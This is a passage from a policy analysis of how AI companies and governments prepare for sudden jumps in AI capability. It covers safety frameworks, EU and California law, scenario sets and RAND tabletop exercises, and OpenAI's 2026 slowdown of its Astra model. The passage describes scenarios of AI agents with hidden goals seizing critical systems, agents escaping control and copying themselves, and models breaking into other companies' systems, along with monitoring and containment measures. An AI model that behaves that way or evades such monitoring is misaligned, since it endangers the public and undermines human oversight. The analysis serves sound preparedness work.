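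The rule leaves much to judgement. OpenAI did not define "further development", so staff could disagree about whether it covers small experiments or training a different model that would soon be just as capable. The beta had explicitly allowed work to improve safety to continue. OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough, but the board can reverse their decision.

OpenAI's if-then commitment is incomplete. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework gives examples of safeguards for High models, but for Critical ones OpenAI wrote only that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critic ailabwatch called version 2 clearly better than the beta but "underspecified", and argued that it was not much of a commitment because OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

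Events supported that criticism. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify" its new training practices. OpenAI had foreseen the Critical threshold almost three years earlier, but it had to work out much of its response after a model had reached it.

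OpenAI tightened one part of the trigger in version 2. Under the beta, a model reached Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects", so a model could do enormous damage without meeting the standard. Version 2 changed this to "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second route to Critical, in which a model devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, stayed almost the same.

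The trigger for AI research is more likely to come too late. OpenAI gives two indicators, either of which would mark a model as Critical. The leading indicator is a research agent that outperforms human scientists. The lagging indicator is several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, fast enough that an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 takes about four weeks. If "several" means three months, OpenAI would have about three new generations of model before it could confirm the lagging indicator. It would therefore have to act on the leading indicator, which is harder to define.

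METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the elements that recur in companies' frameworks. METR helped develop the idea of such policies, and Anthropic was the first company to adopt one.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to protect against them, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter ones for more capable models. Anthropic defined the levels it would need soon and left the higher ones largely undefined, as OpenAI later did with its Critical level.

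In October 2024 Anthropic updated its safety framework with a promise to write emergency procedures for pausing training, responding to the theft of a model and handling serious failures of a released model's safeguards. It also promised to run exercises to make sure it was ready. This was similar to the drills in OpenAI's beta framework. When Curi asked about such planning two years later, Anthropic declined to comment.

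The record on safeguards is better. Anthropic's third safety level is mainly meant to stop people of modest means from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. To meet it, the company developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and a model's answers and block dangerous ones. It activated the level in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to do this work, which is plausible because the policy had made the safeguards a condition of launching a sufficiently capable model. In this case, a scenario led to a threshold, then a decision and finally a working capability, though no one knows whether the classifiers have prevented an attack.

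In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause in version 3.0 of its safety framework. One of its reasons was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such studies finish.

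Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also doubted that any company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

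The company points out that it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily. It admitted the problem instead, and deserves some credit for that. A promise that managers privately expect to break is worse than no promise, because governments may rely on it.

The reasons are less convincing as a case for dropping the pause. If tests cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold, a cautious company can set a lower one, and Anthropic did apply its safeguards early when it was unsure. If no company can build adequate safeguards alone, that is the situation in which Anthropic had promised to stop. The better argument is that a pause by one developer may do little for safety if its rivals carry on, and the developer may lose the influence it hoped to use. But this was already true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

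Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A delay is still possible if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In a close race, though, they may never be confident that they are ahead.

Anthropic also has to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grade its own progress. One goal is to keep a record of all its critical development work and use AI to search it for suspicious behaviour by staff or by other AI systems. This could help the company notice incidents sooner. Anthropic must also publish a report on the risks from its models every three to six months, with independent review in some circumstances. It was still publishing these reports in August 2026.

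When Anthropic's new policy came out, Chris Painter of METR warned that danger might now rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. This is a serious objection for anyone concerned about sudden jumps. A public goal can lead a company to build a capability just as a binding rule can, provided it spends the money. But a bad test result no longer obliges Anthropic to stop on its own, so its leaders would have to argue during the crisis about whether to stop.

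### Google DeepMind's early alerts

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has made more use of signposts. Its Frontier Safety Framework, which reached a third version in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and AI research. The company also sets lower alert thresholds, which are meant to warn it that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

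The alerts have led to action at least once. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, although Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the critical level. The company sped up its work on safeguards and prepared to test more often. This is how a signpost should work, provided the safeguards are ready before models reach the critical level.

Google DeepMind's commitments are less firm than its procedure, because it describes much of what it will do as an intention. It also argues that some safeguards are worth adopting only if other developers adopt them too. A rival's decision not to adopt them could therefore weaken Google DeepMind's response, even if an alert had given it enough time to act.

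### Legal duties in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act now obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign the Code agree to develop risk scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. They use these scenarios to work out how a model could cause harm, which tests to run, and how likely and severe the harm would be.

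Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. This may be the most useful duty for readiness, because a company can check whether that date leaves enough time to put the safeguards in place.

The Code has changed which dangers OpenAI considers. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because the harm did not fit its definition of severe. A year later, it brought the risk back as harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, because the Code requires companies to assess it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to achieve more than testing beforehand. The new framework also covers smaller disasters, those that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident.

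California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, focuses on incident response. Large developers must publish a framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. They have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Code's deadlines vary with the harm, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other injuries and damage.

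A reporting deadline can improve readiness indirectly. To tell the state within 24 hours, a company needs staff who can recognise an incident, someone with the authority to report it and a list of whom to call. The same people and procedures would help it contain the harm. But companies are required only to write scenarios and report incidents, not to rehearse their response, so a company could meet every deadline while its model kept running.

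Companies could exploit weak points in both laws. The Code lets them decide how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be. Australian rules similarly let companies choose their own climate scenarios, and box-ticking followed. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer, so the law could leave out some of the most capable models in the world. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not depend on a compute threshold, which is one reason a voluntary policy can still add to the law.

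### Rehearsing the day after

The most recently reported company scenarios concern politics more than safeguards. Curi reported in October 2026 that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through the public and political revolt that would follow an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected something of this kind within six to twelve months.

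According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on "racing to educate members of Congress". The executives believed regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws politicians would turn to after the first disaster. They assumed Democrats would move quickly to shut AI down but would face an economy heavily dependent on AI investment and dangerous models that anyone could already download. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company uses the scenarios in its exercises to prepare for a variety of circumstances and does not treat them as inevitable.

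Preparing laws in advance can be valuable. British civil servants had drafted a pandemic bill giving powers to ministers, and it proved valuable when Covid-19 came. Congress might also write a better law in the week after an attack if it already understood how AI agents work. But AI companies, unlike those civil servants, would be helping to shape the rules that bind them.

Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, sees the scenarios as "useful fiction", stories that a company wants a particular audience, in this case Congress, to hear. He argues that American cybersecurity policy has followed the same pattern for thirty years. Someone describes a catastrophe as inevitable, reporters treat the worry of important people as evidence of the danger, and the fear is supposed to produce a policy that suits whoever told the story. Lawson thinks such stories often backfire.

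His main historical example is a RAND exercise from the 1990s, "The Day After... in Cyberspace II", in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. He writes that in the current war between the United States and Iran, cyberattacks have been Iran's least effective response. The exercise's name comes from *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. President Reagan wrote in his diary that the film had helped to change his views, so a vivid scenario can reach decision-makers.

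Lawson argues persuasively that companies that expect a disaster within a year and spend most of their planning effort on Congress are preparing to protect their position. But a company can have a selfish reason for describing a real danger, and OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems three months before Curi's report. The Iranian example is also weaker than it looks, because planners do not need every scenario to come true, and RAND was using its exercise to decide which research to fund. Lawson himself accepts that thinking ahead and contingency planning are important.

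Curi relied largely on unnamed insiders, and the political planning they described may be separate from the exercises in OpenAI's statement. The same company could be rehearsing both a shutdown and a congressional hearing. Only the shutdown rehearsal would make it readier for a capability jump, since the executives' political scenarios begin after the harm is done.

OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing a short account of one exercise, giving the date, who took part, what they failed to do in time, and what the company changed as a result. The account would not have to reveal how OpenAI's security works. It might be embarrassing, but OpenAI already publishes how long it took to stop a misbehaving agent, so it could presumably tolerate the embarrassment.

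## Government scenario planning for rapid AI progress

Governments publish more about their AI exercises than AI companies do, often through the research institutes that run the exercises for them. They also publish scenarios for their own officials. These documents show what ministries and security agencies think they lack, but rarely what anyone did about it.

### Britain's five futures

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five ways the world might look at the end of the decade. The planners began with six critical uncertainties:

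- how fast AI capabilities improve
- how many companies and countries have access to the strongest models
- whether AI systems stay secure and under human control
- how widely people adopt them
- how many workers they replace
- how far countries cooperate

With six uncertainties, planners don't have to choose between factors such as the speed of progress and the number of companies at the frontier, as they would with two axes, but they have many more combinations to consider. For its first set, in 2023, the office used five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. The planners discarded those that made no sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 set follows the same method.

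| Future | What AI can do by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Few organisations give AI much autonomy, and cyber defences mostly keep up with attacks |
| Open Frontier | The same | Downloadable models nearly match closed ones, and attackers outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People still supervise most work, allies share safety standards, and the economy booms |
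| Transformation Economy | The same | AI replaces many office workers, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI systems with hidden goals gain significant control over critical systems |

Even the lowest capability score means AI substantially better than in mid-2026, so departments cannot use the scenario set to plan for a future in which AI has not improved since then.

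The scenarios leave out any response by the British government so that departments can add their own policies and see what difference those policies make. For example, the finance ministry might be considering a rule that banks must repair software flaws within 30 days. The rule might be enough in Slow Burn, but 30 days would probably be too long in Open Frontier. In Take-Off, the rule would miss the main danger, because the AI systems that repair the banks' software might be causing the trouble. If the scenarios had assumed a successful British response, the ministry could not tell whether it needed the rule.

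The planners changed the content more than the method. They separated job losses from adoption, since people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it, and they rewrote all the evidence and all five scenarios. They added Augmented Growth, the only scenario with entirely new themes, to balance the risks with more opportunities.

The office developed its first set in 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025, and AI changed a great deal in the meantime. The new report cites METR's estimate that the best models could complete software tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, succeeding about half the time. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling roughly every three months. Progress on software tasks doesn't imply equal progress elsewhere, as the office points out, but scenarios published more than a year after they were developed can easily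 miss an important change.

The planners describe outcomes in 2030 and avoid tracking particular models so that the scenarios do not go out of date. The timing is still more likely to go out of date than the descriptions. Even in Take-Off, AI does not outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks until 2029. Some of the forecasters cited by Sarma and colleagues expect AI to do most economically valuable work well before then, so a department that wants to test its plans against an early jump has to change Take-Off to earlier dates itself.

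Slow Burn, the calmest of the five futures, contains a more useful warning about jumps. Slow progress could leave institutions more exposed to a sudden breakthrough, because developers would keep looking for new designs while everyone else relaxed. Departments might use the quiet years to prepare, but they might also cut the budget for it.

The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used its 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies, and that the scenarios are in regular demand. The demand suggests that officials find them helpful, although this evidence comes from the team that produced the scenarios and does not show that any department changed a policy. A department could provide better evidence by publishing the versions of a policy from before and after its stress test.

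### Canada's workshop on superintelligence

Canadian officials looked at more extreme futures. On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a day. The Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted the meeting with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a research institute. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five futures the participants considered.

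In one of the five scenarios, AI progress stalls. In another, called Precarious Precipice, people can mostly control advanced AI, but society has become vulnerable to its misuse and dependent on its decisions. The other three involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks. Several rivals control it in Hypercompetition, one actor controls it in Hyperpower, and nobody controls it in Rogue ASI.

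Superintelligence appears in three of Canada's five futures, while only Take-Off comes close in the British set. An official counting the futures in which a measure would help could therefore get very different totals from the two sets. Neither total would show how likely the measure is to help, because the British planners deliberately gave no likelihoods, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose their futures to draw attention to neglected dangers.

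The workshop's main finding is that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. The advice is sensible, but the workshop is weak evidence for it. The hosts had sent participants a background paper on these futures and invited them to discuss what to do if the futures came true. After a day on that question, participants were likely to conclude that preparation was needed.

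The report's most ambitious recommendation is to prevent anyone from developing AI at or above the human level until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. Canada cannot do this alone, because the leading developers are in the United States and China. Cass-Beggs and da Mota accept this and suggest that other governments lay the foundations for agreements that the leading powers could join later. Canada has more control over another of their proposals, to identify areas such as critical infrastructure where it may need to limit the use of AI and to develop the legal means of doing so. This would give officials a specific power to prepare, although the workshop did not identify one.

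### RAND's "day after" exercises

RAND has run far more AI exercises than either government has described. It uses a method from the 1990s called the Day After, in which officials meet to deal with a crisis that has already begun. In the current version, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), ten to sixteen people play senior American officials advising the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The exercise lasts two hours and requires no preparation.

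An expert briefs the players on the crisis, which is set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players ask questions, discuss what the government should try to achieve and recommend a response. In the second turn the crisis usually gets worse, and they have to decide again. At the end, they review their first decisions, and some groups also consider what the government could have done before the crisis. Notetakers record the discussion. RAND analysts then compare notes from several runs of the same scenario and list the judgements the players struggled with, the capabilities they wanted and the plans they lacked.

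In the Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and are spreading around the world and taking over factories.

The players' response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to mobilise against further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If the attackers were terrorists, they wanted a coalition that included China. If AI agents had escaped human control, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down computer networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so acting on a wrong guess in the first week could rule out the right response later.

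Players in all four runs wanted to switch off dangerous machines but did not know which ones the government could switch off. They would have needed help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of which are abroad. Players also disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some wanted citizens to destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

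Smith and colleagues conclude that the government needs to be able to identify an attacker quickly. This is plausible, but players were likely to say so because they weren't told who the attacker was for the whole first turn. The more informative result is that some measures made sense whoever was to blame, including protecting critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. A government could start on all of these before it has better ways to trace attacks.

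RAND's counts of the players show whose judgement the exercise recorded.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior government leaders | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and 11 of those took part in the fourth run. The other three runs mostly show how researchers think officials would react. That matters most when players say the government lacks a power, because a junior analyst playing the treasury secretary may not know that the power exists.

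The report was also slow to appear for a scenario about a fast-moving danger. RAND started the runs in spring 2025, set the fictional attack in late 2025 or early 2026, and published on 22 October 2025. An official who first learned of the gaps from the report would have had at most a few months to close them before the attack date. The players had more time, which is a good reason to invite the people who would have to act.

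### Agreement and disagreement among the players

RAND's other scenarios cover very different crises. In Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, China starts a $200 billion programme to build, within 12 months, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most kinds of intellectual work. An American company then says it has already built AGI and asks the government for support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that players could not agree on how far to believe such claims or what would follow if they were true. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or slow China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

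This disagreement is about what the government should want, so a better plan would not have removed it. Discovering it in an exercise is useful because a cabinet that first confronts it during a crisis could lose days arguing. Players who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage also wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures. A government could decide in advance who may bypass them, and on what evidence.

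The Viral Uplift scenario, run in ten exercises with 119 participants, produced more agreement. In it, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several countries and groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Surveillance would also help against a natural epidemic, so the case for it does not depend on the scenario. But public health officials already knew this from Covid-19, and the harder task is funding a need that everyone recognises, as with New Orleans's missing buses.

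The largest group of games dealt with the economy. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026, in which people from government, business and civil society faced an economic crisis or its effects on companies and communities. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of work and overwhelm the existing safety net. The report concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government has.

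All 26 games began with advanced AI disrupting the economy, so the players' agreement across them is weak evidence about whether AI will cause mass unemployment. It is better evidence about how well unemployment insurance and retraining would cope if it did, because people who run companies and public services have relevant experience with that question.

### Exercises with European officials

The three exercises that RAND Europe ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France had more suitable players, with 15 to 20 senior government officials in each taking the role of cabinet ministers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the fictional crisis, in which criminals use an AI model called FlowGPT for large numbers of cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting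 against the company would mean admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset.

In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone can download for free. The government can no longer solve the problem by pressuring the first developer. This design is clever because it makes players test the same response in two different futures. A ministry that had prepared only to restrict FlowGPT would learn during the exercise that its preparations were nearly useless.

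Officials in these exercises argued about whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis when they could have been responding. They wanted their governments to agree in advance on a threshold for declaring one. The exercises did not measure how much time this would save, but the delay occurred even among senior officials who knew the exercise was about a crisis.

The officials also could not assess the model independently, so they had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and procurement to obtain more information. A government has the most leverage before it signs the contract, so it should take this measure, too, before any crisis. This approach would not help with the free model from the second turn, whose developer may want nothing from the government.

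### What an exercise report can establish

Reports like these are useful for identifying questions that no participant can answer. If a group of experienced officials cannot say who may order a power company to disconnect its control systems, one run of the exercise is enough to justify asking the government's lawyers. The lawyers may find that a minister already has this authority, in which case the officials need training more than a new law.

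Claims about which capability matters most need stronger evidence. The players might have produced the same list after reading a briefing paper, and none of the exercises had a comparison group that read one instead. RAND could test this by randomly assigning some groups to play the scenario and others to spend two hours reading and discussing a briefing. Independent experts could then judge the recommendations without knowing which groups had played.

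RAND has had enough participants for such a trial. Girven reports that the programme ran 52 exercises on nine scenarios in its first year, and describes them as a growing body of evidence on how people reason about AI. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. Most of these exercises are hard to use as evidence because the groups differed in many ways at once. RAND also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs.

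Smith and colleagues propose something close to an experiment. In later runs, some players might have a tool to trace the attack quickly, or might face the same attack with better-protected infrastructure. If groups with the tracing tool still chose the wrong response, the government would have a reason to spend money elsewhere. For a fair comparison, RAND would have to assign the tool at random and keep the rest of the scenario the same.

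Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 games, run over four years, of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about possible AI futures. They report that races between developers are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial. The facilitators have watched many groups make similar choices, so their observations deserve attention. But a game's rules can encourage races, and the facilitators are not the best judges of how much the players learned.

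Follow-up is the other weakness. Girven says that the aim of RAND's exercises is "not prediction but preparedness", and it is reasonable not to judge them by whether a scenario such as AI agents attacking Los Angeles comes true. But RAND could check preparedness by asking officials six months later whether they had found out who can order a shutdown, and by asking their agencies for the resulting plan. Smith and colleagues list only further exercises and analysis as next steps.

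### Exercises for people who can spend money or change the law

In a US Army exercise in May 2026, executives from 14 technology companies discussed an imaginary crisis in the Pacific in 2027, in which an enemy's AI attacks Army networks faster than people can defend them. The Army had set aside money for rapid purchases before the exercise began, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* (2026). It planned to buy some of the AI tools that came up in the exercise and have two cyber defence units test them.

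This removes one of the delays that followed the Hurricane Pam exercise. It also creates a conflict of interest, because technology companies have a reason to recommend their industry's tools. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, seems to have been aware of this conflict. He wrote down 19 lessons and said none of them was a product.

His main lesson was that the Army had to decide how much risk to accept from AI agents that act without human approval. He asked his staff to work out how that level of risk should differ between peacetime and war. A general who attends the exercise can order such work the same week. But the Army had announced only plans, and a seminar in which executives take turns giving advice cannot test whether an AI agent would stop an attack without disabling the Army's own network.

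Legislators who take part in an exercise can propose laws to fix the problems it reveals, which generals and civil servants cannot do. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, led members of two US House of Representatives committees through a tabletop exercise on cyberattacks by AI agents (described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*). If the players found that no agency had the authority to respond, some of them could propose a law to grant it. Officials who found the same gap could only record it in a report that legislators might not read.

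### From two exercises to a playbook

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American infrastructure from attack, went further than most by turning its exercises into a published procedure. In June 2024 it brought government and industry together at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, to rehearse a cyberattack on an AI system. Participants said such an attack would need a different response from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

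CISA used the exercises to draft a playbook on how companies and government should work together after such an incident. AI developers and infrastructure companies tried out the draft at the second exercise, which the AI company Scale AI hosted, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Manchester's hospitals had also used an exercise to test their draft plan for sharing out casualties. Testing a draft is a better use of an exercise than asking people what a plan should contain, because participants can find the step that doesn't work while there is still time to change it.

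CISA published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025, about seven months after the first exercise. About 150 specialists had taken part in the two exercises. The playbook describes how companies can voluntarily share information about incidents and weaknesses in AI systems, and what CISA may do with it. Of the four things that readiness requires, the playbook mainly supplies procedures. Companies and agencies must still find the people and money, and CISA gains no new authority to make companies share information.

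Nobody seems to have published an account of a company or agency using the playbook in a real incident. This is only weak evidence that it has gone unused, because companies share such information in confidence and have little reason to publicise it. CISA could settle the question without naming anyone by publishing how many reports it has received and how long it took to warn others.

CISA called the playbook a "living document" and promised regular updates. Ten months later, CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommended that AI companies help update CISA's incident response playbooks. It also called for regular exercises, contingency plans for AI scenarios and a way to learn from incidents. These recommendations suggest that the government had not put all of these measures in place after the 2024 exercises.

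The exercises had also concentrated on attacks against AI systems, but by October 2026 American agencies were writing guidance on AI agents that exceed their instructions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CISA and the National Security Agency, is for organisations that train, test or use highly capable agents. Its definition of a "control incident" covers only significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. Companies that had rehearsed sharing information about a hacker would still need to practise stopping their own agents.

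The new guidance is broader than the playbook. Its ten voluntary practices include preparing staff, monitoring agents, shutting down unwanted activity and checking the containment before work resumes. NIST bases them on established cybersecurity guidance, including its own, so they would probably have looked similar without the 2024 exercises. But CISA helped write them, which gave the agency a chance to pass on what it had learned.

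CISA's role in a future crisis is less certain. In November 2026 the White House was promoting a new AI task force that did not include the agency. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* that experts warned the task force could struggle to work with the operators of critical infrastructure. Some of those operators had tested CISA's draft. A playbook loses much of its value if the people who know it are not involved in the response, and a company with an urgent report may no longer be sure whom to call.

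### Scenarios without capabilities

CISA started with a procedure it wanted to write, but most official scenarios, including AI Scenarios 2030, start by describing a possible future. AI Scenarios 2030 is therefore open to Mengesha and colleagues' objection that such scenarios rarely specify what a government must be able to do. Take-Off raises the possibility that AI systems could gain control of critical infrastructure, but a minister also needs to know who could disconnect them, under what law, and how long it would take.

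Britain's system for managing emergencies makes the gap harder to fill. The National Risk Register, the public version of the government's classified risk assessment, concentrates on acute risks, such as floods and terrorist attacks, which happen suddenly. It treats AI as a chronic risk, one that gradually weakens the economy, society or national security. Emergency planners are given a reasonable worst-case scenario to prepare for when a risk is acute, whereas a chronic risk is more likely to lead to a long-term policy.

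The classification suits some effects of AI, such as a slow loss of office jobs. It also leaves out less than it seems to, because the register lists cyberattacks on infrastructure as acute risks, and a bank whose systems have failed needs much the same help whether or not the attackers used AI. But the classification works badly for an AI agent that escapes from its developer and starts copying itself. Planners prepared for a cyberattack would look for an attacker to deter or arrest, as RAND's players did in the first turn of Robot Insurgency, but there might not be one.

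The government can reply that it never intended the scenarios as emergency plans. The Government Office for Science says they are deliberately broad so that every department can use them, and that policy teams should work out the consequences for their own areas. It suggests using them to stress-test policies, check plans against unexpected shocks, support contingency planning and provide early warning. It also wants them to give departments a shared baseline, so that they do not plan around incompatible assumptions about AI.

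This is a good defence of the document. A foresight team cannot know which pumps, payment systems or hospital networks each department depends on, and any list of capabilities it wrote would soon be out of date. A shared baseline also has advantages, although anything the five futures leave out may be missing from every department's plans. But the defence holds only if departments do the remaining work, and a busy policy team can attend a workshop on Take-Off, find it interesting and return to its usual business.

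The government could make that less likely by asking each department to respond briefly to the scenarios. The finance ministry, for example, would choose the two futures that threaten payments most, name the official who would take charge in each, and list the powers that official lacks. It could then check its answers in a two-hour exercise with the banks. If nobody at the exercise knew who could cut an AI agent off from the clearing system, the ministry would ask its lawyers and set a deadline for the answer.

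## What companies and governments did when AI capabilities jumped in 2026

A deadline for the lawyers helps only if it falls before the next dangerous model comes out. Three times in 2026, new AI capabilities left little time to prepare. The US government cut off two Anthropic models in June, and OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August. In December, governments and companies hurried to replace encryption after researchers testing unreleased AI models found weaknesses in it.

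Each response followed some planning, but that doesn't show the planning caused it. OpenAI might have slowed down even without a safety framework, because its models had just broken into another company's systems. The evidence would be better if a measure applied exactly where a plan said it should, or if nobody could have put the response together in the time available without earlier work.

### OpenAI's decision to slow down Astra

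OpenAI already had some experience responding to rising capabilities when it tested Astra. It had strengthened its safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Astra was much more capable than that model. In one expert-led assessment, it built an attack that bypassed a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

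| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stopped some research work after the break-in at Hugging Face |
| 6 August | Concluded in the evening that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra |
| 7 August | Announced this and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Disclosed that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold and that it would change its framework |
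| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, a pause it links to the break-in in its September account. The break-in's role in the decision to hold back the largest run is less clear. In its post of 18 August, OpenAI gave both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, and it told Axios that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

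At least one measure did follow from the threshold. OpenAI already required monitoring whenever it trained or tested its most capable models with tools. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. A general reaction to the break-in would not explain why OpenAI singled out Astra, which had played no part in it.

The framework's rule about halting development at the Critical level had less visible effect. On 7 August OpenAI concluded only that Astra might be Critical, and it let work that met the new requirements continue. The large training run for future versions of Astra restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical and said in the same post that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI may well have followed its rule, but the rule never caused a separate halt that outsiders could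 observe.

The framework probably helped most with speed. OpenAI reached a conclusion one evening and made a public announcement, with a list of restrictions, the next day. Its staff did not have to argue about whether a model this good at hacking mattered, because they had settled that in 2023. Building the safeguards then took almost four weeks. OpenAI could wait because it controlled the release date, but a payments company cannot delay attacks while it hires engineers. Delaying the release did not remove the danger from Astra itself, however, since a model can escape from its developer's computers before release.

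Much of what OpenAI built in those weeks was new. Its staff defined stricter rules for isolating research work from the internet and moved projects to the new environments one at a time, starting with safety research. They also expanded a monitoring system that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstates this as a fifth of a computing cluster, when the estimate covers only the monitored work. That is still a lot of computing power, and an organisation with none to spare could not have expanded its monitoring so quickly.

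### The conditions of Astra's release

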